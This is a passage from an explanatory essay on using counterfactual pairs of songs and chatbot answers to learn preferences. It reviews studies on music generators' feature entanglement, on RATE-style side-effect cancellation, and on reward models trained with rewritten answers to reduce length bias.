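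The test is worth running only if its result affects later songs. If the generator keeps making driving songs with female singers, the listener will like 90% of them under either explanation. The result matters if the listener gets tired of the voice, or if the service wants to avoid the narrowing loop described earlier.

### Can a generator change only one feature?

All of these methods assume that a generator can change one feature and leave the rest alone. This is difficult partly because musical features depend on each other. Switching to a male singer may require a lower melody or a different key. Slowing a song from 120 to 100 beats per minute makes it 20% longer unless the generator also cuts something.

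Changing one phrase in a request may not change the intended feature. *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (Wang, 2026) gave three music generators sets of requests that differed only in an instruction about key or beat. Without a beat instruction, 96.9% of Stable Audio 3's clips had four beats to the bar, but only 56.3% did when the request specified four beats. Another generator, LeVo2, made mostly four-beat music whether the request specified three beats, four or neither. A learner comparing "three-beat" and "four-beat" songs from LeVo2 would usually be comparing two four-beat songs.

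Editing a written score gives more control. *YuE2* (2026) describes a generator that writes a score and turns it into audio. The researchers edited the melody, harmony or rhythm of a few bars, then regenerated the whole song from the new score. The new songs had the intended pitch for 84% of the edited notes and the intended chords for 80% of the edited harmony. Agreement with the unedited melody and harmony ranged from 90% to 94%. These figures don't cover the singer's delivery or the sound of the instruments, which could also affect a verdict.

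When the score isn't fixed, changing the style changes much more of the music. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) had the same generator set the same lyrics in five styles. All 69 electric blues songs were in minor keys and about half were in 6/8 time, while nearly all the country songs were in major keys and none were in 6/8. Key, metre and tempo alone identified the style 77% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The melodies also differed about as much as if the generator had started again. A listener who prefers the country version may therefore be responding to the major key or the tune.

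Yu and colleagues also tested vocals with the score held fixed. When they asked for a male or female voice, an automatic classifier detected the requested kind in 41 of 64 cases, compared with 32 when they didn't specify a voice. Nobody checked the results by ear, so some of the failures may be the classifier's mistakes.

Automatic checks can have their own biases. *Beyond Genre* (2025) found that models used to analyse music associate female vocals with genres such as R&B and soul. Such a model might report a change of genre when only the singer had changed.

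Systems that edit existing recordings have side effects too. *Evaluating Music Context Preservation* (Vishe, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the unintended changes made by four of them. Two systems that replaced, added, removed or isolated instruments changed the tempo by about 20 beats per minute on average. The same measure averaged less than 1.4 for artificial edits that left the tempo alone, so measurement error probably doesn't explain most of the change. It may explain some, since tempo is harder to detect when an edit leaves only one instrument.

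Features can also be linked inside the generator. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, found one direction in a model's internal state that raised the pitch of notes and another that lengthened them. The two directions overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.49 (0 would mean they were unrelated). High passages in the training music often had short notes, which may explain the overlap. With the overlap removed, both features changed as intended 89% of the time, only slightly more than the 85% before.

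Holding everything else fixed can also prevent the intended change. *AnchorSteer* (2026) found that an editing method that kept strictly to the original's structure often failed to produce the requested instrument or genre.

### Cancelling the side effects

Side effects of an edit average out over many pairs if they are random, but not if they always accompany the edit. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial solution for text. When a language model rewrites a negative film review as a positive one, it may also correct the typos, so a higher score for the rewrite may be due to the spelling. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the positive version back into a negative one, then compares the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, so only the sentiment should differ.

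The same method could work for songs. Suppose a song with a female singer has a utility of 2. Switching to a male voice lowers the utility by 0.2, and regenerating the audio dulls the sound, which lowers it by another 0.5. The male version then has a utility of 1.3, so comparing it with the original would wrongly put the effect of the voice at 0.7. If the generator turns the male version back into a female one with the same dull sound, the new version has a utility of 1.5, and comparing the two regenerated versions gives the correct difference of 0.2.

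This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and don't change how much the voice matters. If the generator slows the song when it adds a male singer and speeds it up again for a female one, the difference in tempo will remain.

### When a machine labels the pairs

Developers of chatbots already train reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CROME. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. CROME also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences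 that don't help answer the question.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, CROME raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. The best earlier method tested reached 82.5%. On questions where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 65% to 83%. With the Bradley-Terry model, CROME did better than the earlier method overall but worse on difficult chat questions, with 65.8% against 69.2%. The researchers also acknowledge that other attributes may change along with the intended one.

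Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, studied reward models' tendency to favour long answers. They had a language model rewrite answers at different lengths with the same meaning, and with different content at about the same length. In 47% of a sample of comparisons where the longer answer had originally won, changing only the length usually reversed a reward model's preference. They used these cases to retrain reward models.

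After adjustment for length, a chatbot trained with one of the new reward models won 37% of comparisons against a reference chatbot, compared with 19% with the original reward model. Its answers were also 45% shorter on average. But on pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, the new reward model's accuracy was only 49%, up from 25% but about the same as guessing. The training seems to have removed a bias towards length without teaching the model much about what people preferred instead.

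Later methods try to make the pairs more reliable. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to make small edits instead of letting a language model rewrite freely. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one model writes an alternative answer and another checks that it deserves the opposite label.

In all of these methods, a machine or its developers select the feature that should matter, and nobody asks the person to judge the new pairs. This is reasonable for accuracy, which nearly everyone wants in an answer. It is harder to justify for length, because some people find a longer explanation easier to follow. For music, it could prevent the reward model from learning the listener's own taste. A language model might rate clear vocals above muffled ones, and the reward model would then be trained to score clear vocals higher, even for a listener who loves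 muffled ones.

A machine can still make the pairs for a listener to judge, but the listener can't judge nearly as many. The length study trained its reward models on 412,286 comparisons, which would take one person more than 56 years at 20 a day. A music service could use the listener's few comparisons only for features on which tastes differ.
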